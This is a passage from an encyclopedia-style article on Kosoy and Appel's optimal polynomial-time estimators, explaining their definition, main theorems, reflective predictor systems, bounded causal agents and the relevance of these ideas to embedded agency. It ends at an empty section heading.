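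Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, developed the theory. The draft used the term "optimal predictors". MIRI's announcement of the finished paper, *New paper* (2016), used "optimal polynomial-time estimators" instead, as does the journal version, *Optimal Polynomial-time Estimators* (Kosoy and Appel, 2020).

### The definition

The best estimate has to be defined for a whole family of questions. For a single question such as whether 7614829 is prime, some program simply prints the right answer without calculating anything, and the same goes for any finite list of questions. The definition therefore covers infinitely many questions, arranged by size, and has four ingredients:

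- **A distribution $D^k$ over questions for each size $k$.** The questions are strings of bits, and $D^k$ gives the probability of meeting each one.
- **A bounded function $f$ to estimate.** If $f$ is 1 for yes and 0 for no, the estimates act as probabilities.
- **Limits on resources.** Programs must run in polynomial time. There are also limits on how many coins they may flip and on the length of their *advice*, a short string, fixed for each size, that a program receives free of charge.
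- **A class $\mathcal{F}$ of errors that count as negligible.** One choice is all functions of $k$ that shrink faster than $1/k$, $1/k^2$ and every other such power.

A program $P$ within these limits is an optimal predictor if, for every other program $Q$ within them, there is a negligible $\varepsilon$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(P(x) - f(x))^2\right] \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}\left[(Q(x) - f(x))^2\right] + \varepsilon(k)$$

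for every size $k$. The average is over questions $x$ drawn from $D^k$ and over any coin flips.

Average squared error is lowest when an estimate matches the actual frequency. If the answer is yes for 70 per cent of the questions that look alike to a program, an estimate of 0.7 has an average squared error of 0.21, while an estimate of 1 has 0.3. In ordinary probability theory, the conditional expectation of $f$ is the function of the available information with the lowest expected squared error. Kosoy and Appel keep this characterisation but replace "function of the available information" with "efficient program".

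The guarantee holds only on average and only asymptotically. The predictor can be badly wrong about any particular question, or about every question in a class that $D^k$ makes rare enough. A program that outputs nonsense for all sizes up to a billion can still be an optimal predictor. Even an estimate of exactly 1 doesn't imply that the answer is yes, because squared error puts only a finite penalty on a confident mistake. Kosoy and Appel mention a logarithmic penalty as a possible remedy, but say it creates other difficulties.

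Earlier work on logical uncertainty mostly tried to assign a probability to every sentence of a formal language, as logical induction also does. According to the draft, this may not always make sense. A bet that there are no odd perfect numbers could perhaps only be settled by someone finding one. A bet on the continuum hypothesis, which the standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute, could never be settled. Optimal predictors avoid these cases by starting with a function $f$ that has a definite value for every question. As a result, the theory applies to a conjecture only as a member of a family, not on its own.

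### Errors that look like noise

An optimal predictor's errors have no pattern that an efficient program could use. To see why, let a *test* $S$ be an efficient program that looks at the question and at the estimate $P(x)$, and outputs a number between $-1$ and 1. Suppose the test tends to be positive when the estimate is too high and negative when it is too low, so that

$$\mathbb{E}[(P - f)\,S] = \delta > 0$$

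Then we can improve the estimate by subtracting $\delta S$ from it. Expanding the square gives

$$\mathbb{E}[(P - \delta S - f)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(P-f)^2] - 2\delta^2 + \delta^2\,\mathbb{E}[S^2] \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}[(P-f)^2] - \delta^2$$

because $S^2$ is at most 1. The corrected program is also efficient, so if $P$ is optimal, the improvement must be negligible. This means $\delta^2 \leq \varepsilon$, so $\delta$ is at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. If $\delta$ is negative, the same correction works.

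In the prime number example, suppose every number gets the same probability of 0.43 per cent, and the test $S$ outputs 1 if 2 or 3 divides the number and 0 otherwise. The test outputs 1 for two thirds of the numbers, and the estimate for all of these is 0.0043 too high, so $\delta$ is about 0.0029. Subtracting $\delta S$ lowers their estimate to about 0.14 per cent, and repeating the correction brings it closer to 0.

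The converse also holds. If no efficient test correlates with the errors of $P$, then $P$ is optimal. For any rival $Q$,

$$\mathbb{E}[(Q-f)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(P-f)^2] + \mathbb{E}[(Q-P)^2] + 2\,\mathbb{E}[(Q-P)(P-f)]$$

The difference $Q - P$ is an efficient test, so the last term is negligible. The middle term can't be negative, so $Q$ can outperform $P$ by at most a negligible amount. Kosoy and Appel compare this to geometry, where the line from a point to the nearest point on a plane meets the plane at a right angle. They call the results *orthogonality theorems*.

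The corrected program depends on $\delta$, which may change with $k$ in a way no program can predict, so it has to get $\delta$ from its advice. A rough value is enough, since rounding $\delta$ down to a power of two still gives at least three quarters of the improvement. For a $\delta$ of one millionth, the advice need only contain the exponent 20 and a sign, which takes six bits. Advice whose length grows like the logarithm of $k$ is always sufficient. The converse needs no advice and doesn't lose a square root. The absence of correlation is therefore a slightly stronger property than optimality, and most of the later theorems use it, although uncorrelated errors can still be large.

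### A fixed bit that no efficient program can guess

In an example from cryptography, the errors are as large as a sensible estimate can make. A *one-way function* $g$ is easy to compute, but no efficient program can recover an input from its output except with negligible probability. Much of cryptography relies on such functions, though nobody has proved that they exist. Suppose $g$ is one-way and never gives two inputs the same output.

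Let $x$ and $y$ be random strings of $k$ bits each. The question consists of $g(x)$ and $y$, and the answer is the parity of the bits of $x$ at the positions where $y$ has a 1. If $x$ is 1011 and $y$ is 0110, then $y$ selects the second and third bits of $x$, which are 0 and 1, so the answer is 1.

Only one $x$ fits $g(x)$, so the question determines the answer. But Goldreich and Levin proved that no efficient program guesses the bit correctly with a probability noticeably above one half. Cryptographers call such a bit a *hard-core bit*. Kosoy and Appel prove that the program that always outputs 1/2 is an optimal predictor for it.

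The proof turns a better predictor into a better guesser. The constant 1/2 always has a squared error of 1/4. Suppose an efficient program $Q$ had an average squared error of at most $1/4 - \eta$. A guesser could run $Q$ and answer 1 with the probability that $Q$ outputs. Its chance of being wrong is the average distance between $Q$'s estimate and the true bit, which is at most the square root of the average squared error:

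$$\sqrt{\tfrac14 - \eta} \;\leq\; \tfrac12 - \eta$$

So the guesser would be right with probability at least $1/2 + \eta$, and the theorem rules this out unless $\eta$ is negligible.

A reflective oracle also gives the liar $L$ a probability of one half, but in that case the output is random. The hard-core bit is fixed, and whoever chose $x$ can compute it immediately. Its probability of one half reflects what an efficient reasoner can work out from the question alone.

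### Which rules of probability survive

If these estimates are to count as probabilities, they should at least approximately obey the usual rules. For example, they should be calibrated, meaning that of the questions with estimates between 70 and 80 per cent, 70 to 80 per cent should have the answer yes. Kosoy and Appel prove this with a margin of $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\alpha}$ on either side, where $\alpha$ is the share of all questions with estimates in that range. If $\varepsilon$ is one millionth and $\alpha$ is 1 per cent, between 69 and 81 per cent of those questions have the answer yes. With the same $\varepsilon$, if only one question in a million falls in the range, the margin is 1 and the proportion of yes answers could be anything. The result also requires enough advice to write down a number to within a negligible error.

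Linearity is the easiest rule to prove. If the errors of $P_1$ and $P_2$ don't correlate with any efficient test, neither does the error of $t_1P_1 + t_2P_2$, because it is a weighted sum of their errors. The combination is therefore optimal for $t_1f_1 + t_2f_2$.

For conditional probability, let $L$ be a set of questions. The conditional estimate of $f$ given $L$ is an optimal predictor for questions drawn from $D^k$ with the promise that they belong to $L$. Let $\chi_L$ be 1 on $L$ and 0 elsewhere. The familiar formula then becomes a theorem:

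$$P_{f \mid L} = \frac{P_{\chi_L f}}{P_L}$$

Dividing an optimal predictor for $\chi_L f$ by one for $\chi_L$, and cutting off values outside the range of $f$, gives an optimal predictor for $f$ given $L$. The errors that count as negligible grow by a factor of one over the probability of $L$. For example, if $L$ holds once in a thousand cases, the guarantee is a thousand times weaker. If the probability of $L$ shrinks too fast as $k$ grows, the guarantee becomes vacuous. Multiplying $P_{f\mid L}$ by $P_L$ gives an optimal predictor for $\chi_L f$ without this loss.

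Independence takes more work. One would like to multiply an estimate of $f_1$ by an estimate of $f_2$ to get an estimate of $f_1f_2$. The error of the product splits into two parts:

$$P_1P_2 - f_1f_2 = P_1(P_2 - f_2) + (P_1 - f_1)f_2$$

No efficient test correlates with the first part, since multiplying a test by $P_1$ gives another efficient test. The second part contains $f_2$, which may be too hard to compute. This difficulty can be avoided if the question has two independently drawn halves and an efficient program can generate second halves *together with their answers*. A test can then draw its own second half and answer instead of using the real ones, without changing the average correlation. Kosoy and Appel compare such a program to an examiner who can't solve hard problems but can set them with known solutions, for instance by multiplying two large primes and asking for the factors.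 Their general theorem also covers questions that don't split into two independent halves, provided $f_1$ depends on only part of the question and one can efficiently sample the rest with its answers.

If the errors of two predictors $P$ and $Q$ are uncorrelated with every efficient test, the predictors must nearly agree. Both errors are uncorrelated with the difference $P - Q$, and subtracting one correlation from the other leaves $\mathbb{E}[(P-Q)^2]$, which is therefore negligible. This assumes that questions of size $k$ are almost never longer than some polynomial in $k$.

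In general, two optimal predictors for $f$ given $L$ must agree only on questions in $L$, the ones that can occur, and may differ widely on others. But if $L$ is hard to predict, meaning that an optimal predictor for $L$ never gives it a probability below some fixed fraction of $L$'s overall frequency, the two also agree outside $L$, with a larger margin of error. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent's beliefs about the bill it doesn't take can be arbitrary. This theorem suggests that such "what if" estimates are stable when the agent can't efficiently foresee its own choice, but it doesn't help an agent that is already sure it will take the five.

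### Existence, and the role of advice

Every problem of this kind has an optimal predictor if the predictor may use advice, even when $f$ is uncomputable. Kosoy and Appel write $j$ for the size of the question and add a second parameter $k$, the computing budget. For each pair $(j, k)$, the advice is the program with the lowest average squared error when run for $k$ steps, among all programs up to a certain length. The predictor runs this program.

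The permitted advice length and number of coin flips must grow steadily with the budget, meaning that they never shrink and that some polynomial increase in the budget at least doubles them. Logarithmic growth qualifies, because squaring the budget doubles its logarithm.

A rival may take $k^2$ steps when the predictor runs its chosen program for only $k$. The predictor is sure to match that rival only once its own budget is about $k^2$. But squaring the budget can't keep making a large difference. Consider the budgets 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, each the square of the one before. If the squared error is between 0 and 1 and never rises with the budget, it can fall by more than 0.1 on at most nine of these steps. So the predictor comes close to its rivals at most budgets, on a scale where each squaring counts equally. The class of negligible errors expresses this. A shortfall $\varepsilon(j,k)$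 belongs to it if, for some constant $M$ and polynomial $p$,

$$\sum_{k=2}^{\infty} \frac{\varepsilon(j,k)}{k \log k} \;\leq\; M \log\log p(j)$$

This standard is lenient. A shortfall of $1/\log k$ counts as negligible, though with logarithms to base 2 it is still about 5 per cent at a budget of a million steps. The predictor may also do much worse than its rivals over whole ranges of budgets. And if a program can compute $f$ exactly in slightly more than polynomial time, such as $2^{(\log j)^2}$ steps, the answer already counts as certain.

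The theorem doesn't show how to find the advice. Kosoy and Appel suggest thinking of it as the result of a long calculation done beforehand, which the program then uses to answer questions quickly. That interpretation works only if the advice is computable, and for some problems it isn't.

A second theorem removes this difficulty when a program can generate questions together with their answers. The answers may be noisy, as long as they are right on average for each question, up to a small error. If the generating program needs no advice, neither does the predictor, which is still optimal among programs with logarithmic advice. The predictor draws a sample of questions and answers, tests every program of up to about $\log k$ bits on the sample, and uses the one with the lowest squared error. Because the search covers all short programs, it also covers every short advice string that a competing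 program might use.

The method is efficient only in the theoretical sense. With a budget of a million steps and values of $f$ between $-1$ and 1, it draws 722 samples and tries 1,048,575 programs, none longer than 19 bits, on each sample. If every run takes the full million steps, the total is about 760 trillion steps.

Without advice or such samples, an optimal predictor may not exist. Suppose there is one yes-or-no question for each size, such as whether the $k$-th program halts. At every size, either the program that always outputs 1 or the program that always outputs 0 has no error. An optimal predictor must do nearly as well as both at every size, so its error must shrink to zero. It would then solve the halting problem for all large $k$, which no program can do. One bit of advice per size makes the problem trivial, because the bit can be the answer.

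Kosoy and Appel prove a version of this for computing budgets. If the questions in such a family are easy to generate, but no randomised program can decide them in slightly more than polynomial time, then the family has no optimal predictor without advice.

### Translating one problem into another

Complexity theorists compare problems by *reduction*, an efficient translation of the questions of one problem into questions of another with the same answers. An ordinary reduction doesn't always preserve optimal predictors. For example, suppose the problem is to compute the parity from $x$ and $y$ themselves. Replacing $x$ with $g(x)$ translates this into the hard-core problem without changing any answer. The optimal estimate for the translated question is 1/2, even though the bit can be computed from the original question.

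The translation fails because it loses information. Kosoy and Appel therefore require a reduction to be *pseudo-invertible*, meaning that an efficient program can take a translated question and sample the original questions that could have led to it. The translated questions also must not fall too often on cases that are rare in the second problem. Under these conditions, translating a question and then applying an optimal predictor for the second problem gives an optimal predictor for the first.

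With such reductions, some classes of problems have a *complete* member, to which every other problem in the class reduces. One such class consists of the NP problems whose questions an efficient program can generate. In an NP problem, every yes answer has a short proof that is easy to check. In the complete problem, one randomly chosen program generates the question and another defines what it asks. If the two programs for a particular problem have 200 bits in total, they are chosen with probability $2^{-200}$. This probability doesn't depend on the size of the question, so an optimal predictor for the complete problem yields one for every problem in the class. In practice, a factor of $2^{200}$ in the error margin would make the guarantee worthless for questions of any size one could reach.

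Logarithmic advice is enough for an optimal predictor of the complete NP problem, by the general existence theorem. No advice is probably too little, since a predictor without advice would imply unexpectedly fast algorithms for some NP problems. Kosoy and Appel leave open whether advice of constant length is enough. It is enough if NP problems are easy on average, a possibility that the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo named "Heuristica" and that most researchers consider unlikely. If NP problems are hard on average, the answer is unknown.

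## Optimal predictors that predict one another

The existence theorem in the previous section concerns the best program for estimating a given function $f$. When agents predict one another, the function isn't fixed in advance, because each agent's actions depend on its own predictor's estimates of the others. Kosoy addressed this case in two 2015 forum posts. *Reflection with optimal predictors* proves that suitable predictors exist, and *Implementing CDT with optimal predictor systems* builds agents from them.

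### Why the earlier theorem does not apply

Suppose a function runs its own predictor and returns 1 if the estimate is at most 1/2, and 0 otherwise. This is the liar $L$ in a new form. The construction in the earlier theorem would measure the squared error of every short program and give the predictor the best one as advice. But changing the advice changes the function. If the current advice is a program that outputs 0, the function returns 1, so the best program outputs 1. With that program as advice, the function returns 0, so the best program outputs 0.

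Any fixed estimate differs from the function's value by at least 1/2, so its squared error is at least 1/4. Another program that the function doesn't depend on can output the correct constant with no error, so a deterministic predictor is far from optimal.

Suppose the predictor now tosses a coin and outputs either $1/2 + \delta$ or $1/2 - \delta$. The function runs the predictor with fresh coins, so it returns 1 half the time, whatever estimate the predictor gives on the run being scored. The estimate therefore differs from the function's expected value of 1/2 by $\delta$. No rival can have an error below zero, so the predictor's squared error exceeds the best rival's by at most $\delta^2$, or 0.0001 if $\delta$ is 0.01. $\delta$ can't be zero, because a predictor that always outputs 1/2 makes the function return 1 every time, but it can shrink as the computing budget grows.

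### Reflective systems

*Reflection with optimal predictors* defines a *reflective system*, which consists of

- a set of computations, each with an index $n$,
- for each computation, a probability distribution over questions of every size $j$, and
- for each computation, a function $f_n(x, \pi)$ with values between 0 and 1, where $x$ is a question and $\pi$ is a list of predictor programs.

The list contains a program for each combination of computation, question size $j$ and computing budget $k$, together with the number of coins the program tosses. The functions can therefore read the predictors' source code as well as run them, and they have no time limit.

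The functions need only be continuous in $\pi$, meaning that for any question and any list, finitely many entries of the list determine the function's value to any desired precision. A function that depends on only a thousand predictors satisfies this. The liar's jump at 1/2 is also allowed, because a program that gives a slightly different estimate is a different program.

The predictors run in time polynomial in $j$ and $k$ and receive advice of logarithmic length. The new feature is that the advice may be random, with an independent draw for every computation, size and budget. Write $P[a]$ for the list of predictors with the drawn advice $a$ written into their code. Each predictor $P_n$ has to estimate the average

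$$R_n(x) = \mathbb{E}_a\left[f_n(x, P[a])\right]$$

The predictors form an *optimal predictor system* if every $P_n$ is an optimal predictor for $R_n$. By the theorem, every reflective system has an optimal predictor system. There may be infinitely many computations, and the functions need not be computable.

As in the previous section, the theorem judges errors on average over budgets. Take any function $\varphi(j)$ that grows without bound, and set a limit of

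$$t_\varphi(j) = 2^{(\log j)^{\varphi(j)}}$$

with logarithms to base 2. Draw a budget below this limit at random, in such a way that each squaring of the budget counts equally. In the version used for agents, the predictor's average shortfall must be at most a constant times $1/\varphi(j)$. This is a weak guarantee at any practical size. For $j = 65{,}536$ and $\varphi = 10$, the limit is a number with about a trillion binary digits.

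### The fixed-point argument

The proof resembles the one for reflective oracles. For every computation, size and budget $k$, a guess specifies a probability distribution over the first $k$ programs. The functions can consult a list of programs drawn from the guess. An acceptable response gives each predictor a distribution over programs that, when run for $k$ steps, have the lowest average squared error against the functions' values.

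Each budget allows only finitely many programs, so a best one always exists. The average error of a mixture of programs is the average of their errors, so any mixture of best programs is also best. These facts, together with continuity, meet the conditions of the infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem, so some guess is an acceptable response to itself.

At this fixed point, each program is the best one for predicting the functions' values under a random draw of advice, but the definition requires the best estimate of their average. The program being scored and the programs that the functions consult come from independent draws, so for each question

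$$\mathbb{E}[(P_n - f_n)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(P_n - R_n)^2] + \mathrm{Var}(f_n)$$

The variance is the same for every program being scored, so the program with the lowest error against $f_n$ also has the lowest error against $R_n$. As in the previous section, averaging over budgets handles rival programs that take more than $k$ steps.

### Coins, budgets and random advice

To fit the coin-tossing liar into this framework, let $f$ be the probability that one run of the predictor outputs at most 1/2. We must also specify which predictor the function runs, since there is one for every budget.

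If the function always uses the predictor with budget 1,000, there is a simple solution without coins. That predictor outputs 0, the function returns 1, and the predictors at all other budgets correctly output 1. The predictor with budget 1,000 is completely wrong, but a single budget has so little weight in the average that the error is negligible.

A stronger version of the liar function averages the estimates over all budgets below some limit and over all coin tosses. It returns 1 if this average is at most 1/2, and 0 otherwise. Coin tosses no longer help the predictors, because the function averages over them. With fixed advice, the average is fixed, so the function's output is too. A rival can output this value exactly, so the predictors' estimates must be close to it at nearly all budgets. But if nearly all the estimates are close to 1, their average is above 1/2 and the function returns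 0, and if nearly all are close to 0, it returns 1.

Random advice solves this by having one random bit at each budget $k$ determine whether the predictor outputs $1/2 + 4^{-k}$ or $1/2 - 4^{-k}$. These deviations shrink so quickly that the bit at the smallest budget determines which side of 1/2 the average falls on. The function therefore returns 1 in exactly half of all draws, so its expected value is 1/2, and the predictor at budget $k$ is off by only $4^{-k}$.

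### When fixed advice is enough

For a single, fixed function, random advice is unnecessary, since one can replace it with the best string it might contain. In a reflective system, this replacement may change the functions. A second theorem gives conditions under which it does little harm. There must be finitely many computations, and each function may depend only on the predictors' expected outputs, which we write as $q$. If these change from $q$ to $q'$, the functions must satisfy

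$$\mathbb{E}\left[(f_n(x,q) - f_n(x,q'))^2\right] \leq c_n\, \left(\mathbb{E}\left[(q - q')^2\right]\right)^{\alpha_n}$$

where the average on the right is over computations, budgets and questions. The constants $c_n > 0$ and $0 < \alpha_n \leq 1$ must be the same for all question sizes. This is a *Hölder condition*, which ensures that small changes in the predictions cause only small changes in the functions.

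Under these conditions, a system with fixed advice of logarithmic length exists. One can construct it from a system that uses random advice by giving each predictor its best advice string. By the uniqueness theorem for optimal predictors, the new estimates are close to the old ones, so the functions change very little and the new predictors are still optimal.

The stubborn liar violates the condition, because a tiny change in the average estimate can switch its answer from 1 to 0. A liar that instead returns 1 minus the average estimate satisfies the condition with $c = \alpha = 1$, and predictors that always output 1/2 are correct for this liar.

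Neither theorem shows how to find the advice. MIRI describes programs with advice as, roughly, programs with infinitely long source code. An earlier result shows that some predictors can learn from sample questions instead of advice, but neither post extends this result to reflective systems.

### Bounded causal agents

The second post uses these systems to build agents that follow causal decision theory (CDT) with limited computing power. They play a *distributional game*, in which the players and their actions stay the same but a randomly drawn question $x$ determines the payoffs, which lie between 0 and 1. For example, the payoffs might depend on whether $x$ is prime. Every player sees $x$ and does the following:

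1. It draws a budget at random below its limit $t_{\varphi_n}(j)$, again counting each squaring equally.
2. It runs its predictor at that budget to estimate the utility of each of its actions.
3. It takes the action with the highest estimate and breaks ties at random.

Player $n$'s predictor estimates a function $f_n$ of a question and an action. The value of $f_n$ is the player's expected utility if the player takes that action while all the other players follow the same three steps with their own predictors. This is the causal recipe, since only the player's own action changes. Each function depends on finitely many predictors, so it is continuous, and the existence theorem provides an optimal predictor system for all the players at once.

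Let $s$ be the players' resulting strategies. The equilibrium theorem says that for any rival strategy $A$ within certain limits, player $n$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[u_n(s)] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}[u_n(A, s_{-n})] - O(\varphi_n^{-c})$$

for some $c > 0$, where $s_{-n}$ stands for the other players' strategies. In other words, no player can gain more than a vanishing amount by switching to another strategy that it has the resources to carry out.

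An agent that picks the action with the highest estimated utility usually favors actions it overestimates. An optimal predictor avoids this bias because its errors don't correlate with any efficient test, and an efficient program can check which action the agent picks. On average, the estimates for the chosen actions therefore match the utility those actions bring. The same is true of the actions a rival strategy would choose. Since the agent never prefers an action with a lower estimate, the rival does no better on average.

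The rival's running time must be at most polynomial in $t_{\varphi'}(j)$, where $\varphi' = \varphi_n^{1-\varepsilon}$ for some $\varepsilon > 0$. This restriction is needed because the agent sometimes draws a budget too small to compete. The chance of drawing a budget below $t_{\varphi'}(j)$ is about $\varphi_n^{-\varepsilon}$, or 10 per cent if $\varphi_n = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 1/2$.

### Players of different strength

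The players may have different computational limits, which addresses a doubt about reflective oracles. A commenter on *World-models containing self-models* observed that an agent with an oracle can already see the probabilities of a smarter agent's actions, whereas a theory of bounded agents has to explain how a weak agent can reason about a strong one. In an optimal predictor system, the weak agent makes the best estimate it can within its computational limits. If the strong agent's move depends on a hard-core bit that only the strong agent can compute, the weak agent gives each move a probability of one half. A reply in the same discussion suggested that optimal predictors could play the role of reflective oracles for bounded agents, but described both as tools for analysis.

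Limited players can also be in equilibrium where unlimited players would not be. Suppose a hard-core bit that neither player can compute decides who wins Matching Pennies if the coins match. If both always show heads, each wins with probability one half as far as it can tell, and switching to tails doesn't help. Players who knew the bit would have to randomise to be in equilibrium.

A commenter on *Implementing CDT with optimal predictor systems* hoped the theorem might explain what very rational players do in large games, for which no polynomial-time method of finding approximate equilibria is known. Kosoy replied that the setting is not very relevant to that question, because the number of strategies in it stays constant and the difficulty comes only from how the payoffs depend on $x$.

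### Matching Pennies with bounded players

In the uneven version of Matching Pennies, the matcher gains twice as much from matching heads as from matching tails. In equilibrium, the matcher shows heads half the time and the other player shows heads a third of the time. Both of the other player's actions are then worth 1/2.

If the other player's predictor gave exactly 1/2 for both actions, that player would break the tie evenly and show heads half the time. Heads would then be worth 1/2 to the matcher and tails only 1/4, so the matcher would always show heads. The predictor therefore has to make errors that put heads slightly ahead in a third of cases. As with the liar, these errors can be tiny and can come from coin flips, random advice or differences between budgets.

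The theorem guarantees that the players play close to the equilibrium. If neither player can gain more than 0.01 by switching, both probabilities of heads are within 0.02 of their equilibrium values.

The equilibrium the agents play can still depend on the predictors, as it did on the oracle. In the earlier coordination game, the predictors form an optimal system if they predict that both agents will choose action 1, and also if they predict that both will choose action 0. The agents therefore need a common source of advice, just as oracle agents need a common oracle.

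### Agents that choose with soft odds

The post also considers agents that don't always take the action with the highest estimate. A *thermalizer* chooses each action with probability proportional to $2^{u/T}$, where $u$ is the action's estimated utility and $T > 0$ is the temperature. (Using $e^{u/T}$ instead only changes the scale of $T$.) If there are two actions, with estimated utilities 1 and 3/4, and $T = 1/4$, the agent takes the better one with probability 2/3. As $T$ falls, the agent approaches a strict maximiser.

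This rule maximises what the post calls *free utility*, $\mathbb{E}_s[u] + T\,H(s)$, where $H(s)$ is the entropy of the agent's strategy, a measure in bits of how random it is. For the thermalizer's strategy $s$ and any other strategy $r$,

$$\mathbb{E}_s[u] + T\,H(s) = \mathbb{E}_r[u] + T\,H(r) + T\,D(r \,\|\, s)$$

The last term contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the strategies are the same and positive otherwise. In the example, the thermalizer's free utility is about 1.146, compared with 1 for always taking the better action and 1.125 for tossing a fair coin.

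The equilibrium theorem for thermalizers has the same form as before, with free utility in place of expected utility. Entropy is never negative and is at most $\log_2 m$ for $m$ actions, so a thermalizer can gain at most $T \log_2 m$ in ordinary utility by switching, apart from the vanishing error.

In the uneven Matching Pennies, let $x$ be the probability that the matcher shows heads and $y$ the probability that the other player does. If the estimates are exact, the thermalizers' odds satisfy

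$$\frac{x}{1-x} = 2^{(3y-1)/(2T)}, \qquad \frac{y}{1-y} = 2^{(1-2x)/T}$$

With $T = 1/4$, the matcher shows heads 57 per cent of the time and the other player 40 per cent. With $T = 0.01$, the figures are 50.5 and 33.4 per cent, close to the Nash equilibrium. The other player shows heads about a third of the time because heads is worth 0.01 less than tails, and at this temperature that difference makes tails twice as likely.

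The predictors no longer need to make deliberate errors, because the agents' probabilities vary smoothly with the estimates. The post proves that fixed advice is enough if all players have the same $\varphi$ and $1/T$ grows no faster than $\varphi^{1/4-\varepsilon}$ for some $\varepsilon > 0$. Approaching strict maximisation by lowering $T$ takes a lot of computation. Even at the fastest permitted rate, $\varphi$ has to grow more than sixteenfold each time $T$ is halved, and $\varphi$ is an exponent within an exponent in the computing limit.

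Thermalizers also cooperate sometimes in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but only by chance. With the payoffs used for the oracle agents, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1/3 whatever the other player does. At $T = 1/3$ each thermalizer cooperates a third of the time, and at $T = 1/30$ about once in a thousand games.

### Publication and later work

These theorems did not go through journal review with the rest of the theory. Kosoy and Appel left them out of their paper, except for a mention in the closing discussion as a possible model of bounded players in games. The proofs are in the forum posts, which omit several steps on the grounds that they are closely analogous to earlier proofs.

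In the 2015 discussion, Kosoy thought building a version of AIXI with optimal predictors would be relatively straightforward, but planned to work first on agents that reason about *logical counterfactuals*, or what would follow if their own program had a different output. A post on that subject, *Logical Counterfactuals for Random Algorithms*, followed in January 2016.

Kosoy later approached embedded agency through *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses need not include an exact description of the true world. In an interview with AXRP (2021), Kosoy explained that an agent that reasons about itself can't have a perfect model of itself, so it soon faces a world that none of its hypotheses describes exactly. According to AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy and Appel published work developing the theory further in late 2021.

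## How much of the embedded agency problem the two frameworks solve

Demski and Garrabrant divide embedded agency into four problems:

- **Decision theory:** how an agent should choose when its own choice is one more fact about the world.
- **Embedded world models:** how an agent can model a world that is larger than itself and contains it.
- **Robust delegation:** how an agent can build a more capable successor, or grow into one, that still pursues the original goals.
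- **Subsystem alignment:** how to keep an agent's own parts from working against each other.

"Embedded Agency" stresses that the four parts of the problem overlap. Reflective oracles grew out of the problem of self-reference, and optimal predictors out of the problem of logical uncertainty. Both problems belong to the part about world models, so the two frameworks cover the four parts very unevenly.

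### Decision theory

A reflective oracle lets an agent compare its actions exactly, even when other agents are reasoning about it. But someone has to supply a program that specifies what each action would lead to, and the bounded agents built on optimal predictors need such a program too.

Kosoy and Appel's theorem on "what if" estimates goes a little further. Suppose an agent faces many versions of the five-and-ten problem, and some efficient program gives the correct payoff whenever the agent takes the ten. If the agent can't efficiently predict which bill it will take, its estimate of the payoff for taking the ten will, on average, nearly match the program's output, even in the versions where it takes the five. The agent therefore values the ten-dollar bill at about ten dollars.

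Another approach is functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. This requires knowing what would follow if a deterministic program had a different output, and nobody has defined that precisely in mathematical terms. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this problem by making the agent uncertain about which program it is, so that it can condition on any action without contradiction. But its beliefs about actions it doesn't take can still be badly wrong, as in the five-and-ten problem.

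Neither framework helps with choices that depend on what the agent would have done had it observed something else. Demski and Garrabrant give a card game as an example. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability $p$ that the card is high. Alice pays $p^2$ dollars whatever the card is. Bob pays the squared error of his estimate, $(1-p)^2$ dollars for a high card and $p^2$ dollars for a low one, so he does best by stating his true belief.

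If Alice draws a low card, she can show it and lose nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, so she loses a dollar whenever she draws a high card, or 50 cents on average. If she never showed a card, Bob would always say 1/2 and she would lose only 25 cents.

Causal agents with a reflective oracle lose the 50 cents. They play a Nash equilibrium, and in every equilibrium of this game Alice shows a low card, because she takes Bob's response to hidden cards as given. Bounded causal agents have the same problem, apart from small errors. An agent that follows *updateless decision theory* hides the card, because it does whatever its earlier self would have committed to. But its earlier self would have to foresee every situation, and an agent smaller than its world can't do that.

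### World models

Reflective oracles achieve most on the grain of truth problem. With an oracle, an agent's hypotheses can include worlds that contain the agent itself and other equally powerful agents, which Demski and Garrabrant call a very general solution to the problem. Optimal predictors help with the related problem of logical uncertainty by defining the best estimate an agent can make of facts it has no time to work out.

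Neither framework models how a small agent simplifies a large world. People plan in terms of tables and chairs rather than atoms, and they switch between levels of description that may contradict each other. Sometimes a better theory doesn't include the things an agent cares about, which researchers call an *ontological crisis*. In both frameworks, a hypothesis is a program that outputs symbols, and the rewards or questions come from outside. The mathematics doesn't identify objects or explain how to carry a goal from one description of the world to another.

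The learning agents also keep part of the old boundary between agent and world. Even when an agent predicts its own actions, it receives a history in which actions and percepts are already labelled. A robot has no such labels and would have to work out which physical events are its percepts. A falling rock could also destroy the machinery that produces its actions.

### Trust in successors

Demski and Garrabrant want an agent to be able to trust a smarter successor without predicting exactly what it will do, which is called *Vingean reflection*. Someone driving to a new city trusts their later self in the same way when they plan the route but not each turn of the wheel.

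Reflective oracles are a poor tool for studying how an agent can trust a successor that reasons better than it does. If an agent already knows the consequences of everything it believes, then knowing that its successor will act rationally amounts to knowing which optimal policy the successor will follow. The agent has nothing left to take on trust and little reason to build a better reasoner. Meulemans and colleagues also leave out agents whose policies can be changed, either by the agents themselves or by the environment, and list safe self-modification as an open problem.

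Optimal predictors fit the problem better. A weak chess program can't predict a much stronger program's moves, but it may learn from past games that the stronger program wins 95 per cent of the time. Similarly, an optimal predictor could estimate how often a successor succeeds at a given kind of task. But it would need advice or a record of similar cases, and a successor is most useful on tasks that nobody has tried. The estimate also requires a definition of success, and much of the difficulty in delegation is stating what one wants.

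Optimal predictors also partly address *Goodhart's law*, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal once people optimise the measure. In its mildest form, the option with the highest score is likely to have been scored too high. Demski and Garrabrant note that a Bayesian estimate corrects for this, but it often takes too much computation and can be trusted only if the prior reflects reality well enough. An optimal predictor makes the correction with limited computation, since its errors don't correlate with any efficient rule for choosing options. But this guarantee holds only on average over a fixed distribution of questions. A powerful search may find options that are extremely rare in that distribution, where the estimates can be arbitrarily bad.

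### Conflict among an agent's own parts

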